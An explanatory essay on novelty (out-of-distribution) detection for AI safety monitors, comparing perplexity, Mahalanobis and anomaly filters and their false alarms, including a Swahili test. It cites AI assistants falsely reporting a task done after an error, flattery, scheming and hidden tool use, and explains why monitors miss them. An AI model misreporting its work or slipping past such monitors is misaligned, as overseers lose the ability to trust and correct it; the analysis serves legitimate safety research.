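The gain on jailbreaks is large, but on the last three failures the monitors are close to useless with or without the OOD scores. Feng and colleagues introduce their idea with the example of an assistant that claims to have added an item to a to-do list when the software had returned an error. They show a detector catching it, but in the results above the best monitor caught fewer than 3 percent of conversations of this type.

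They attribute part of the failure to the way perplexity averages over words. Under the usual definition, a 200-word conversation in which each word has a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If a lie makes five of the words very surprising, with a probability of one in a thousand each, the perplexity rises only to about 9. If flattery makes 100 of the words mildly surprising, at one in 30 each, it rises to about 15, even though the flattery matters less than the lie.

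For the Mahalanobis distance, they suggest that a guard model's internal representations lose distinctions that its training did not require. Li and colleagues had found the same with cats and dogs.

The threshold in these tests controls only false alarms. Lyons Keenan and colleagues likewise suggest setting a threshold based on the false alarm rate on trusted data. The 2018 theorem limits missed cases, but neither of these methods does. Such a limit would be hard to obtain for language models, because the mixture sample would already have to contain the new failures.

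### Does unfamiliar mean unsafe?

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes basing safety almost entirely on novelty detection. It argues that a list of harmful things will always be incomplete, so a filter should learn what safe use looks like and flag everything else. It also argues that attacks must depart from normal language to work, so a filter can detect them without any examples of attacks.

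Their filter uses three text encoders to turn each prompt into lists of numbers, then measures where the prompt lies relative to its neighbours among about 40,000 safe prompts. A standard anomaly detector, such as a one-class SVM, converts these measurements into a score. When set to catch 95 percent of harmful texts, the filter wrongly flagged 2.0 and 3.5 percent of safe prompts in two tests of offensive language, compared with 75.2 and 61.7 percent for the best specialised safety model.

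Differences this large raise the question of what the filter learned. The harmful texts in both tests were Twitter posts and the safe ones were instructions to an AI assistant, so a filter could do very well by telling tweets from instructions, without detecting harm at all. Shafaei and colleagues warned about this kind of pairing in 2018. Ganguly and colleagues have better evidence from a test of harmless prompts that safety filters often reject by mistake. On that test, they report 75 percent fewer wrongful refusals than with traditional methods.

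They also report consistent results across more than 14 languages after training only on English. But if the safe prompts in that comparison were all English, a filter that rejected every non-English prompt would have scored just as well. Feng and colleagues tested for this by translating 500 harmless conversations into Swahili. The table shows the benefits and drawbacks of each addition to their guard model.

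| Added to the guard model | Bad conversations caught (%) | False alarms on Swahili (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.8 | 0.0 |
| A model's own statement of its uncertainty | 41.2 | 1.1 |
| Perplexity | 43.1 | 10.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 44.8 | 98.4 |
| Mahalanobis distance, after adding 20 Swahili samples | 44.8 | 7.6 |

This is the best evidence that an input can be new without being harmful, since the detector rejects nearly everything in Swahili even though none of it is harmful. Feng and colleagues reply that developers can quickly teach the detector about a harmless novelty, and the last row supports them. But someone must first notice the problem and check the samples. Because the benchmark has no harmful conversations in Swahili, it also does not show whether the 20 samples made the detector more likely to miss them.

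The number of false alarms for each failure caught depends on how rare the failures are. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, of which 100 are bad in ways the guard has never seen and 10,000 are harmless conversations in Swahili. If the bad ones resemble the benchmark, the guard alone catches about 39 of them, and adding the Mahalanobis score raises this to 45. With or without the score, staff also receive about 9,900 false alarms from familiar conversations. The score adds another 9,840 from the Swahili conversations, or 760 after the correction. Catching six more bad conversations may be well worth the extra alarms if it prevents a catastrophe, but not if there are so many alarms that staff stop reading them.

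Defenders of novelty detection can answer that the alternatives are no better. A larger guard model does not solve the problem, because in a second family of models, a guard with 1.5 billion parameters and an OOD score did at least as well as one about 20 times larger without the score. Broader training is not a reliable substitute either. When Feng and colleagues trained guards on six of the seven failures and tested them on the seventh, variety itself clearly helped with hidden tool use and scheming but made little difference for most of the others. If no training set covers everything, a system needs some way to detect unfamiliar inputs before it can respond to them cautiously.

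Critics' second objection is that a capable system can do damage in a situation it knows well, which more data about unfamiliar inputs does not address. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves give the example of a digital assistant that knows how to book flights with a credit card but books the wrong destination. The software engineer's biography is another example, since it was an ordinary input that set off a hostile response.

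Part of the answer is to monitor outputs as well as inputs. In Feng and colleagues' tests of scheming, flattery and control, the user's prompts were familiar and only the responses were new, but the OOD scores still helped. Mechanistic anomaly detection goes further and examines the processing between input and output. The first objection still applies in a new form, because unusual processing is not necessarily harmful, as Bob's correct answers show. When Filan (2023) interviewed Mark Xu, who worked on the method at ARC, they discussed how to relate such anomalies to bad behaviour as one of the method's core problems.

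Finally, flagging an anomaly is useful only if the system can then do something safe. A chatbot can withhold an answer until a person has reviewed it, though this causes a delay. A car whose steering fails on a motorway can't wait for a review, and neither can a system that runs a power grid. ARC proposes shutting a model down and retraining it on the flagged case, but concedes that even a temporary shutdown could be catastrophic in some high-stakes situations, and that people may be unable to judge the flagged case at all.
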